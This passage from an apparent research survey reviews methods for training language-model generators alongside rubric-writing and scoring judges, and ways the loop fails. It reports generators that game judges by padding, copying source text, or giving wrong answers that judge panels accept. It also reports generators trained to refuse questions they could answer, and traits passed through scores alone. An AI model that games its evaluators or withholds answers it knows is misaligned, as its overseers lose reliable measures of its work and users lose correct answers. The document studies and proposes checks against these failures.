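Here $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the scores of the supposedly better and worse outputs, and $f$ is 1 if the rubric has the required format and 0 if not. If a correctly formatted rubric gives the newer output 0.8 and the older one 0.5, its reward is 0.21 + 0.3 = 0.51. If both outputs score 0.6, the reward is 0.30. If the newer one scores 0.4 and the older one 0.6, the reward is 0.16.

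This reward favours criteria that a small scorer can apply reliably. One request was for the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. An untrained rubric writer listed five equally weighted criteria, such as using a correct method to find the maximum. After training, it put 80% of the weight on the answer being 144. Across 100 test requests, the share of criteria that contained a specific value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. Training doesn't fully explain the rectangle rubric, because the prompt already recommends a weight such as 0.8 for a checkable answer. The rubric writer also has to solve the problem itself, and if it gets the wrong area, the scorer will reward the wrong answer.

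All three kinds of pair depend on a guess about which output is better. If the generator gets worse between two versions, temporal contrast rewards rubrics that score the later, worse outputs higher. Temporal contrast still gave the best result, an average of 69.3 on twelve benchmarks, eleven of which are scored using known answers, tests or rules. The other two kinds each averaged 68.6, and a mix of all three averaged 67.8.

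### One table of scores for both models

Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, get rewards for the generator and the rubric writer from the same scores. Both start from one Qwen3 model, whose weights stay frozen, and each has its own *LoRA adapter*, a small set of added weights that training changes instead. For each medical request from HealthBench, the generator writes four answers and the rubric writer writes four rubrics. A frozen scorer, DeepSeek-V3.2, then scores every answer on every rubric. An invented example with three rubrics shows how this works:

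| | Rubric 1 | Rubric 2 | Rubric 3 | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| Answer B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| Answer C | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Answer D | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Standard deviation | 0.22 | 0 | 0.11 | |

The row averages are the generator's rewards. GRPO turns them into advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so answer A becomes more probable and answer D less. The standard deviations at the bottom reward the rubric writer for separating the answers. On their own, they would give the three rubrics advantages of +1.22, −1.22 and 0. Rubric 2 adds the same amount to every answer, which gives the generator no training signal, so rubrics like it become less probable.

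A large spread doesn't mean that the order is right. If rubric 1 gave the same four scores in reverse, its standard deviation would still be 0.22. Ding and colleagues therefore add three more rewards, and each of the four has a weight of 0.25:

- *Diversity* measures how much the criteria in a rubric differ in meaning.
- *Alignment* is a model's rating of how similar the rubric is to one that physicians wrote for the same request.
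- *Constructiveness* is the improvement in the answers, measured on the physicians' rubric, after the generator revises them with the new rubric as a guide.

Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence, because the reward that varies most between rubrics has the most effect on the GRPO update.

The physicians' rubrics are the only outside information in this design. In a second version, Ding and colleagues removed the alignment reward and measured constructiveness on the generated rubric itself. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter generator. RaR-Medicine is another medical benchmark, MT-Bench tests general conversation, and FollowBench tests instructions with several constraints:

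| Training | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 23.8 | 45.7 | 7.50 | 38.8 |
| Physicians' rubrics as fixed criteria | 27.8 | 42.2 | 6.04 | 32.5 |
| EvoRubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 7.74 | 53.9 |
| EvoRubrics without physicians' rubrics | 34.0 | 41.7 | 6.55 | 34.5 |

Without the physicians' rubrics, the generator improved almost as much on HealthBench, the source of its training requests, but fell below its starting point on the other three benchmarks. A small amount of outside information seems to have kept the two models from adapting too closely to each other. The evidence is limited because Ding and colleagues ran each experiment once and DeepSeek-V3.2 graded both the tests and the training outputs.

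### Training both halves of the judge

In EvoLM and EvoRubrics, the scorer never improves. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains both parts of the judge, the rubric writer and the scorer, in turn. Its system, Rubric-ARM, uses fixed preference labels, so the generator is not part of the loop. The generator trains afterwards, with both parts of the judge frozen.

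The rubric writer and the scorer both start as Qwen3-8B models with supervised training. While the scorer trains, the program stores one rubric for each pair of answers. The scorer uses that rubric to compare the answers and receives a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label, plus a reward for addressing every criterion in the required format. While the rubric writer trains, the scorer stays fixed, and a rubric receives a reward of 1 if the scorer picks the labelled answer when using it.

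The scorer trains first because its mistakes make the rubric writer's reward noisy. A good rubric earns nothing if the scorer misapplies it, and a useless one earns 1 if the scorer guesses correctly. If the scorer is right with probability $p$, the variance of this reward is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.24 at 60% accuracy and 0.09 at 90%. Xu and colleagues split the variance of the rubric writer's update $\hat g$ into two parts:

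$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g) = \mathbb{E}_r\big[p(r)(1-p(r))\,\|u(r)\|^2\big] + \mathrm{Var}_r\big(p(r)\,u(r)\big)$$

Here $r$ is a rubric, $p(r)$ is the scorer's accuracy with it, and $u(r)$ is the gradient of the rubric's log probability. The first part comes from the scorer's unreliability. The second comes from differences between rubrics and disappears when the scorer trains on a stored rubric.

Xu and colleagues prove that the rubric writer's updates are noisier than the scorer's early in training, but the proof assumes a minimum ratio between the sizes of the two gradients, an assumption that is essentially the conclusion rearranged. The experiment is better evidence. Training the rubric writer before the scorer lowered the judge's average accuracy on ten tests from 74.8% to 72.4%. Most of that drop came from a single test of precise instructions, where accuracy fell from 41.9% to 24.4%.

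The generator trained with this judge also did slightly better on IFEval, which uses rules to check whether an output follows its instructions. Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.3 before training, 80.4 after DPO with Rubric-ARM, and 79.5 with an earlier judge that also had a rubric writer and a scorer but was trained only with supervised learning.

### Rewards from an outside check

A program can check factual claims against evidence that neither model controls and base the reward on the result, but checking every claim takes a lot of work, since an eight-sentence biography contains about 30. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to find the claim most likely to be false, so the program checks only that one.

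The generator writes a biography, the critic names a claim in it, and a validator checks the claim against Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0, and if it is true, the rewards are reversed. The critic also gets 0 for a claim that doesn't appear in the biography, so it can't gain reward by inventing errors. Both models then train with DPO. The generator learns to prefer biographies that passed the check to those that failed. To train the critic, it is made to name four claims per biography and learns to prefer the false ones.

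The method relies on the fact that every claim is true exactly when the weakest one is true. Wu and colleagues write this as a game:

$$\max_{\pi_g}\,\min_{\pi_c}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y,c)\big]$$

Here $\pi_g$ is the generator, $\pi_c$ is the critic, and $R$ is 1 if output $y$ to request $x$ passes check $c$. The generator tries to raise the average of $R$ and the critic tries to lower it. A single check can replace checking everything only if the critic finds an error whenever there is one. If 3 of the 30 claims in a biography are false, a critic that picks one at random finds an error 10% of the time, and the biography earns full reward the other 90%. This may be why the generator's accuracy fell from 65.3% to 64.1% at first, before the critic had learned to find mistakes.

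After training, 88.9% of the claims in Qwen3-8B's eight-sentence biographies were correct. A method that checked every claim reached 86.7% and needed 439,000 checks, compared with 77,000 for this one. The validator's results are essential to the improvement. When Wu and colleagues replaced them with random ones for a 4-billion-parameter generator, accuracy was 60.7%, slightly below the 61.9% before training.

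For programming, the critic proposes a test case that the program may fail. The critic's choice matters more here because no list of test cases can be complete. RLAC's generator averaged 53.2 on a set of programming benchmarks after training with 192,000 test cases and 2,000 problems. Training with the dataset's own tests reached 52.3, using 7.86 million test cases and about 22,000 problems. The check is weaker than for biographies, since Wu and colleagues describe the validator as simulated and affected by noisy data.

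### Critics that advise the generator

A critic can help even if it never scores an output. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026), the critic gives advice, and the generator, which the paper calls the actor, uses it to revise its output. DPO then trains the generator to prefer the revision to the original, so that it learns to write the better version without advice.

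The critic's reward comes from a frozen judge, gpt-oss-120b, which reads the request, the original output, the advice and the revision. It gives a score from 1 to 10 based on whether the advice identified a real weakness, whether the generator followed it, and whether that aspect of the output improved. The critic writes four pieces of advice on each output, and GRPO compares their scores. To select pairs for training the generator, the same judge compares each revision with the original, without the advice as input.

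Whether a critic's advice is useful depends on the generator that has to follow it. Kim and colleagues replaced an 8-billion-parameter critic with a 32-billion-parameter one and kept the same 8-billion-parameter generator. The advice scored 0.13 points higher for quality on a ten-point scale, but the generator's score for following it fell by 0.22 points. For one martial-arts story, the small critic suggested adding a rival and giving the mentor a larger role, and the generator mostly did so. The large critic suggested changes to the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax and the ending that all had to fit together, and the generator made only a few of them.

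A critic trained for one generator is therefore less useful to another. On WritingBench, a test of creative and practical writing, Qwen3-8B scored 72.3 before training. After training, it scored 74.6 with a critic trained for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 75.1 with one trained for a smaller Qwen3 model, and 76.0 with one trained for Qwen3-8B.

The critic is trained without any outside check. Kim and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 score 800 of the revisions. It gave the top score to the same revision as gpt-oss-120b for 89.5% of requests. When there were ties, they counted as a match if the two models' sets of top-scoring revisions overlapped. The scores are therefore unlikely to reflect a quirk of one model, but the two models could share a bias.

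### How often to switch

| System | Part of the judge in training | Source of its reward | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoLM | Rubric writer | Score gap between two of the generator's outputs | 50 steps each |
| EvoRubrics | Rubric writer | Spread of scores, diversity, and physicians' rubrics | Both in every step |
| Rubric-ARM | Scorer and rubric writer | Preference labels | Scorer, then rubric writer; generator afterwards |
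| RLAC | Critic | Outside validator | Both in every round |
| Actor-conditioned critics | Critic | gpt-oss-120b | Three rounds, 2,000 requests for the critic and 2,000 pairs for the generator in each |

Frequent switching keeps the judge up to date but gives each model little time to adapt to the other. Rare switching gives them more time, but the generator then trains for longer with an outdated judge. Li and colleagues compared five intervals for EvoLM:

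| Steps before switching | 2 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of twelve benchmarks | 67.9 | 68.5 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 68.7 |

An interval in the middle of the range worked best, but the differences were small. Changing the size of the frozen scorer moved the same average between 66.5 and 69.3 with no consistent trend, so chance may also explain much of the variation between intervals. With 64 requests per step, 50 steps cover 3,200 requests, which is similar to a round in Kim and colleagues' schedule.

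Ding and colleagues argue that updating both models in every step lets the rubrics keep up with the generator. They didn't test a slower schedule, so their results don't show whether switching this often helps. Training for 500 steps took 60.5 hours with their method, compared with 33.9 hours when the physicians' rubrics supplied the reward directly, mainly because scoring four answers on four rubrics takes 16 evaluations per request instead of 4.

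The generator and judge don't need equal numbers of updates. CoRe, a video system from September 2026, takes ten judge steps for each generator step. Extra steps give the judge a better chance to adapt before the generator changes again, but they use more compute. The early dip in RLAC and the better results from training Rubric-ARM's scorer first also suggest that a judge should have some training before anything else depends on it.

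### Moving judges against frozen ones

The case for alternating training depends on whether a judge that keeps learning produces a better generator than one that stays frozen. Four of the systems have been through such a comparison:

| Experiment | Frozen judge | Moving judge | What measured the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoLM, Qwen3-8B | 68.3 | 69.3 | Mostly known answers, tests and rules |
| EvoLM, OLMo-3-7B | 63.9 | 64.0 | Mostly known answers, tests and rules |
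| EvoRubrics, HealthBench | 29.1–34.5 | 36.6 | DeepSeek-V3.2 with physicians' rubrics |
| RLAC, correct claims in biographies (%) | 82.5 | 81.7 | Wikipedia |
| RLAC, HumanEval programming problems (%) | 92.1 | 93.3 | Program tests |
| Actor-conditioned critics, WritingBench | 75.96 | 76.72 | Automatic evaluator |

EvoLM's one-point lead is weaker evidence than it looks. The frozen rubric writer had finished training before the generator started, but it couldn't use temporal contrast, which requires a changing generator. When both versions used inferred questions, the rubric writer that kept training led by 68.6 to 68.0, and when both used rubric-conditioned pairs, it led by 68.6 to 68.3. Two benchmarks, HumanEval+ and AlpacaEval, account for the whole one-point lead, and the frozen version did slightly better on average across the other ten. In the OLMo comparison, the frozen rubric writer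 had no training, yet the results were practically equal.

Another EvoLM result makes it harder to credit the rubrics for the generator's performance. In one run without the reward for correct formatting, only 23% of the rubrics had a valid format by the end, but the generator averaged 69.5, the highest score in that set of experiments. This result doesn't support Li and colleagues' claim that the formatting reward is essential.

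A generator trained with Rubric-ARM's finished models as a frozen judge averaged 67.5, although this judge was more accurate than EvoLM's on RewardBench 2 (56.1% to 46.0%). The judge that was more accurate on a fixed test was not the better one to train with, as in the studies that chose judges by the generators trained with them.

EvoRubrics has a larger lead, beating five reduced versions of the method by at least two points. The table shows the range of scores for those five, one of which froze the rubric writer. All five also beat training on the physicians' rubrics alone, which scored 27.8, so much of the improvement over fixed human rubrics doesn't require a rubric writer that keeps learning.

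Wu and colleagues' biographies are the clearest case of a frozen judge and a moving one teaching different behaviour:

| Critic | Correct claims per biography | False claims per biography | Share correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9 |
| Frozen | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5 |
| Moving | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7 |

The generator made fewer false claims with the frozen critic, partly by saying less. With the moving critic, it made more correct claims than before training and still removed most of the false ones. Wu and colleagues regard the second result as the real improvement. A reader who wants as few errors as possible might disagree, but the comparison shows that the share of correct claims can hide a loss of content.

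In the programming experiment, the frozen critic became less useful as the generator learned to avoid the faults the critic looked for. The share of its test cases that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the share for a critic that kept training stayed above 39%. The effect on the generator was small. The difference between 92.1% and 93.3% on HumanEval is two of its 164 problems.

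Kim and colleagues compared single-stage and moving versions of the actor-conditioned critics, giving both the same amount of data. In the single-stage version, the critic used 6,000 requests, and the generator then trained on 6,000 pairs. The moving version split the same totals across three rounds. Three students compared the outputs on 50 requests without knowing which version produced each one. A majority preferred the moving version on 36 requests, preferred the single-stage version on 5, and called a tie on 8. The remaining request had no majority.

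This is the only comparison here of a moving and a frozen judge in which people assessed the results, and their preference was much clearer than the 0.76-point difference on WritingBench. But the two versions also differed in their training pairs. In the single-stage version, all 6,000 pairs came from the original generator, while in the moving version the later pairs came from generators that had already improved. Lanchantin and colleagues found that fresh pairs help DPO even when the judge doesn't change. To isolate the effect of the moving critic, Kim and colleagues would also need to train a generator in three rounds with a frozen critic.

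## How the loop goes wrong, and the checks that show it

The average reward can't reveal most failures of the loop, whether the judge is frozen or still learning, because it comes from the same judge whose mistakes cause them. Finding these failures takes a second measurement that isn't used in training, and which measurement to use depends on the symptom.

### Reward rises while quality falls

Leo Gao and colleagues mapped this failure in work first released in 2022. They let a large reward model stand in for people, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised a generator against each small one. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, levelled off and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the large model's score followed this curve:

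$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Here $d$ grows as the generator moves away from its starting version, $a$ sets the early improvement, and $b$ sets how fast exploitation cancels it. With the illustrative values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the score peaks at 1.8 when $d$ is 4.5 and returns to its starting level when $d$ is 12.2. Larger reward models gave higher peaks. A developer can't find the peak from the training reward alone, because fitting the curve requires the large model's scores.

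Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, trace the problem to the judge's errors among the highest-scoring outputs, where it has to distinguish excellent from very good. Training pushes the generator towards those outputs, but the starting model rarely writes any, so a test set sampled from it contains few of them. They report that writing rubrics by comparing several strong and varied outputs substantially reduced the problem.

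A rubric can fail because the judge applies it wrongly or because it omits something that matters. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured these two failures separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter generator on medical and science requests, each with its own rubric, and one judge supplied the rewards. A panel of three judges from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the same outputs but had no influence on training. Because the rubrics were the same, any gap between the training judge's score and the panel's score comes from the judges' verdicts.

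Their main diagnostic is the *exploitation rate*, the share of newly earned credit that the panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w N J}{\sum w N}$$

The sums run over all criteria for all test requests. $N$ is 1 if the training judge now passes a criterion that it failed 25 steps earlier, $J$ is 1 if all three panel judges fail it, and $w$ is the criterion's weight. If the judge newly passes ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a weak training judge with a strong one:

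| | GPT-4o-mini as judge | gpt-oss-120b as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical / science (%) | 82.9 / 75.8 | 92.1 / 92.1 |
| Undeserved passes as a share of all verdicts (%) | 10.3 / 19.8 | 4.8 / 5.5 |
| Exploitation rate, medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
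| HealthBench score of the medical generator | Peaked at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain | Still rising at the last checkpoint |

The rise in the rate is more informative than its level. Some verdicts change between checkpoints by chance, and the resulting mistaken passes count as new credit even if the generator has learned no trick. But the rate is also an underestimate because all three panel judges must reject a criterion. Generators with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 points on medical requests, so the larger generator didn't avoid the problem.

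The 53,447 undeserved passes fell into three groups. In 36%, the criterion had several requirements and the output met only some. In 35%, the judge treated something implied or missing as stated. In 29%, it accepted a related idea or a match on the general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. A developer can therefore write test cases for all three kinds of mistake before training starts, and split a criterion with two requirements into two criteria.

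Yu and colleagues guard against credit for implied answers by having the judge only copy out checkable values. In visual tasks, they also hide the picture from the judge, since a judge that sees it might supply an answer the output never gave. Generators trained with the whole method averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points more on 15 benchmarks than generators rewarded only for correct final answers. It is unclear how much of that gain came from restricting what the judge sees.

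### When the rubric itself is at fault

A better judge can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. After the medical run with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the trained generator with its starting version, once with the rubrics and once without. The panel preferred the trained generator on 85.8% of requests when it had the rubrics, but preferred the starting version on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, but conciseness had fallen by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

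The rubrics put 90.2% of their weight on what an output should contain and only 8.6% on correctness and things to avoid. During training, the share of content criteria that the outputs met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria they met for correctness and things to avoid fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Outputs also grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. These results are consistent with the generator earning credit by adding material, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether rebalancing the weights would prevent this. A developer can add penalties for padding and false claims, but can't list every way an answer could be bad.

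*Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports a narrower case, in which an auxiliary reward measured the share of statutes cited in an answer that were authentic. That reward rose from 0.542 to 0.934 during training, while the score for applying the law moved only from 0.667 to 0.669. The generator could raise the reward by adding genuine citations without removing invented ones. An answer with two invented statutes out of four scores 0.5, and adding sixteen genuine ones raises the score to 0.9. The remedy was to drop the auxiliary reward once it stopped contributing, which gave a lower authenticity score but better legal answers. A developer can't use this remedy when the flawed reward is the only one.

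### A stopping signal without a panel

Running three frontier judges at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a signal that needs only the generator. The program puts the rubric in the generator's prompt and samples ten outputs per request. It then computes each output's average log probability per token twice, without the rubric in the prompt and with it:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{mean}\big[\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}\big]$$

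If the averages are −1.1 and −0.8, the gap $\Delta$ is −0.3. A generator that has learned to meet the rubric unprompted would be almost as likely to write such an output without the criteria as with them, so the gap moves towards zero.

In all four main runs the gap followed the panel's scores closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap peaked or levelled off in mid-training, while the training reward was highest at or near the last checkpoint and so gave no sign that training should stop. The gap is only a rough guide to when to stop, because its peak and the peak of the panel's score could be up to 100 steps apart, a large difference in a run whose benchmark score peaked at step 200. The gap also measures how well the generator has learned the rubric, including its faults. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing even though the panel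 preferred the starting model when it judged without the rubric.

Panels can also fail, because judges from different developers can share mistakes. The misleading refusals described earlier deceived both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found a similar problem on questions with known answers. Training against a judge that didn't see the known answers produced wrong answers that judges of other families and sizes also accepted, and combining several judges didn't help. A program caught the errors by checking whether each answer exactly matched the known one.

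When the judge had to write down its own answer before using the candidate's, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers instead of 71.9%. Training on this judge's rewards also prevented the failure. The method requires a judge that can solve the problem and a task with a definite answer, so it helps little with stories or advice.

A KL penalty can't generally replace these checks, because it also holds back useful changes. In a controlled experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), raising the penalty's weight to 0.3 lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821.

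### Outputs fit the measure and lose the answer

In retrieval-augmented generation, a generator answers questions using passages found by a search. Automatic judges often score the output on *faithfulness*, which is how well the passages support its claims. Text copied from the passages is perfectly faithful, even if it doesn't answer the question.

Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, trained generators for this task with GRPO and a related method. The rewards were quick-to-compute measures of word overlap and similar features, which stood in for the criteria that such judges score; no judge supplied the rewards. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, the trained generators averaged an accuracy of 0.21, against 0.51 for the base model, counting only answers that the generator stated itself. Across twelve retrained generators, those that copied more tended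 to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.74.

Copying lowered accuracy when it replaced the answer, but it only cluttered the output when the generator stated its answer first and copied afterwards. Generators that gamed the measure by repeating the question inside tags stayed as accurate as before.

A capped penalty for bad formatting, which is a common safeguard, made the copying worse. In an experiment with six matched random seeds, adding the penalty raised the copy rate to 0.99, compared with 0.27 for a cleaning step alone. The penalty may have removed one easy source of reward and left copying as the best remaining one, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

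Nagori's results can't show how much a generator would copy with the judge in the loop, because stand-ins for the judge supplied the rewards. They do show that the judge would have been poor at detecting the copying, since it would rate the copied outputs as highly faithful. Missing scores were a less obvious sign of copying. RAGAS Faithfulness, an automatic judge for these systems, returned no score for 28–41% of answers from the generators that copied heavily, compared with 4–7% of the base model's answers to the same questions. An average over the remaining answers leaves out many of the outputs that most need inspection.

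*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports the same shortcut when a faithfulness checker does supply the reward. The checker marked the model's own sentences as unsupported 3.2 to 3.7 times as often as copied ones, so copying a sentence raised the expected reward. A 9-billion-parameter generator trained with GRPO copied and nearly stopped writing its own sentences. With a KL penalty, it wrote less.

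The proposed remedy gives the generator credit only for sentences it wrote itself. The generator then copied less and, according to a checker not used in training, wrote more supported sentences. Two other language models compared whole answers and rated this generator equal to the untrained one. They did not prefer any of the other trained generators to the untrained one either. The remedy prevented the loss of quality but did not produce a clear overall gain.

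For tasks like this, a developer should log the share of each output that matches the supplied text, the share of outputs that state an answer, and the share that the judge fails to score. All three are easy to compute. The developer can then check whether a change in them matters by measuring accuracy on a few hundred questions with known answers.

### The judge falls behind the generator

Even a judge that trains alongside the generator can fall behind for a while, as *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) shows. A 32-billion-parameter generator learned to write grant abstracts that could pass for human work, while a 235-billion-parameter judge learned to spot them. The judge's accuracy on current outputs repeatedly fell when a new feature fooled it, then recovered as it adapted. Its accuracy on outputs from earlier in the run stayed high.

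Measuring the two accuracies separately helps locate the fault. A fall on new outputs alone suggests that the generator is producing something the judge hasn't learned to recognise. A fall on both suggests that the judge has forgotten what it learned earlier. To prevent this, the system trains the judge on stored outputs as well. It also computes rewards with a copy of the judge whose weights are a running average of the judge's recent weights, which smooths out sudden changes but leaves the scoring judge slightly out of date.

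A frozen judge can stay accurate as the generator changes. During training in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a frozen judge estimated the probability that each of a small generator's 25,600 answers was correct, and the program logged whether it was. The judge's calibration error, the typical gap between that probability and the share of answers that were correct, was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for an ordinary judge built on the same model. Developers had calibrated both judges on answers from four other models, so the better judge's accuracy carried over to outputs it had never seen. The average reward it gave also never exceeded the generator's true accuracy. This check needs known answers, but a developer can run it on a subset of requests that have them.

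Where there are none, one option is to search the newest outputs for suspicious patterns. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, automated this in a system called Dynalize. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent outputs with their rewards, labelled by whether each scored above or below its group's average. It looks for undesirable behaviour that training is reinforcing and writes at most one new penalty. A smaller judge then checks every output against all the active penalties:

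$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties that apply})$$

If the reward model scores an output 2.0 but the output triggers two penalties, its final score is 1.0, lower than that of an output scored 1.6 with no penalties. The program drops a penalty when sampled outputs no longer trigger it.

Baldo and colleagues trained generators for counselling and creative writing, using scalar reward models trained on human preferences, and measured quality on separate benchmarks:

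| Training | Counselling, peak | Counselling, step 200 | Writing, peak | Writing, step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The reward model gave the worse of the two writing generators the higher score, an average of 12.19 late in training against 10.93 for the better one. Training on the reward model alone also led to heavy repetition. About 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic" whatever the request. Neither habit is a fault in a single output, so the reward model's scores did not reflect its spread. The same happened with the repeated opening lines in Raychev and colleagues' stories.

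Evolving penalties slow the decline but don't stop it, since both generators still finished below their peaks. The penalties also come late. Replies beginning with "Okay" spread just as fast under Dynalize until a penalty explicitly targeted them. Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on the behaviours the system had discovered, but the generator still learned to exploit it, which suggests that training against known exploits doesn't prevent new ones.

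A developer can instead attack the judge deliberately. REFORM, the method in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025), uses a reward model's scores to steer a language model, token by token, towards outputs that the reward model scores wrongly. The outputs are then added to the reward model's training data. This can expose errors before a generator finds them, but the developer still needs some way to tell that a score is wrong.

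*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) adds two steps to the training loop: an adversary looks for weaknesses in the reward, and a repair step corrects them. Compared with training against an unrepaired reward, this added ten to twelve points in three settings with retrieval and four points in one without. In one of the four settings, the gain was 10.3 points with a single frozen 9-billion-parameter model as judge, adversary and repairer. The same model also graded the validation outputs, so neither the search nor the grading would have revealed errors it can't recognise.

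The same problem arises when no weights change. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) improves an agent's prompts, tools and memory while leaving its model fixed. As the agent stops making its old mistakes, the criteria that describe them no longer separate good runs from bad. The system therefore reranks its criteria after each round, sets aside those for mistakes that have disappeared, and restores them if the mistakes return. On unseen tasks it averaged 53.7 with one model and 38.0 with another, while the best competing methods averaged 49.2 and 32.7, though those methods differed in more than their criteria. The system also keeps a change only if it raises the score on separate validation tasks by more than a set margin, a safeguard that would transfer directly to a training loop.

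Alternating updates between the generator and the judge is the more thorough fix, but a judge that keeps learning needs the same checks as a frozen one, only more often.

### The judge's blind spots reach the generator

In the errors described so far, the judge rewards outputs too highly. A judge can also reject good outputs, and when it does so in a consistent pattern, the effect spreads well beyond the training data. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering gave a higher average reward than "I don't know" only when the judge would accept the answer more than half the time.

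At its ordinary threshold, the judge accepted too many wrong answers, and the generator never learned to abstain. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold until the judge accepted only 35% of the untrained generator's answers. The judge then rejected any answer it gave less than a 98% probability of being correct, including "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, which it gave 96%.

Among the 750 training questions, the generator correctly answered twelve about capitals of former states, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers. The researchers then tested a trained Llama model on questions outside the training set, about 187 former-state capitals it had answered correctly before training. It refused 98% of them but still answered questions about present-day countries. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly answered 94% of the questions it had refused,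 so training had stopped it from giving answers it could still produce.

To confirm the cause, they changed only the verdicts on those twelve answers, by hand. With a less strict judge that accepted as many answers as the answer key did, the refusal rate was 5% when the judge accepted all twelve and 90% when it rejected them.

The loss didn't show in overall accuracy or abstention. Generators trained with strict judges withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 questions, and those trained with equally frequent random rejections withheld 26.6. The two groups differed in which questions they refused. With a majority vote of five judges, the two generators still lost 85% and 95% of the category, because the judges were unsure about the same answers.

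Errors about single answers carried over to new questions much less. On training questions, a judge rewarded its own generator's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points.

The check is to record which questions the generator answers correctly before training and count, by category, how many it later refuses. It works only for categories someone has thought to test. As a remedy, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with the generator's own majority answer across many samples taken before training. The generator then earned nearly the same reward on new questions as it did when trained with the answer key, and lost only about one in ten of the former-state capitals. This method relies on the starting model being right more often than wrong, and on answers short enough to count as votes.

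### Traits that pass through scores alone

A judge's preferences can also reach a generator when the outputs are unrelated to those preferences. Earlier research on *subliminal learning* found that a model trained on number sequences written by another model could pick up that model's favourite animal. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested whether a judge's scores alone can pass on a preference, without the generator seeing any text from the judge.

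The generators had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and wrote lists of numbers or invented syllables. The judge was a copy of the generator's starting model that either had a prompt saying it loved elephants, for instance, or had been fine-tuned to prefer them. The reward for each list was the log probability the judge gave it. Training ran for 80 steps of GRPO, which compared eight lists at a time.

A generator's preferences may drift during training for many reasons, so Kim and Choi paired each run with a second one. The second run started from the same weights and used the same prompts, but its judge preferred another animal, such as the tiger. They measured how much more probable "elephant" became relative to "tiger" in each run, and halved the difference between the runs. A consistent difference should come only from the judges' different preferences.

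The researchers repeated this in 48 combinations of generator, type of judge, type of list and pair of animals, and excluded two because the lists failed a validity test. They established transfer in 17 of the 48, at a *false-discovery rate* of 5%, which means that about one in twenty such findings should be a false alarm. Six of the 17 used only numbers. They didn't detect transfer in the other combinations, but this doesn't show that there was none. When they removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges differed, the transfer disappeared.

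The effects were small. A typical value of 0.035 means the twins' odds of one animal over the other differed by a factor of $e^{2 \times 0.035} \approx 1.07$. In several of the established cases, the animal the generator named when asked hardly changed.

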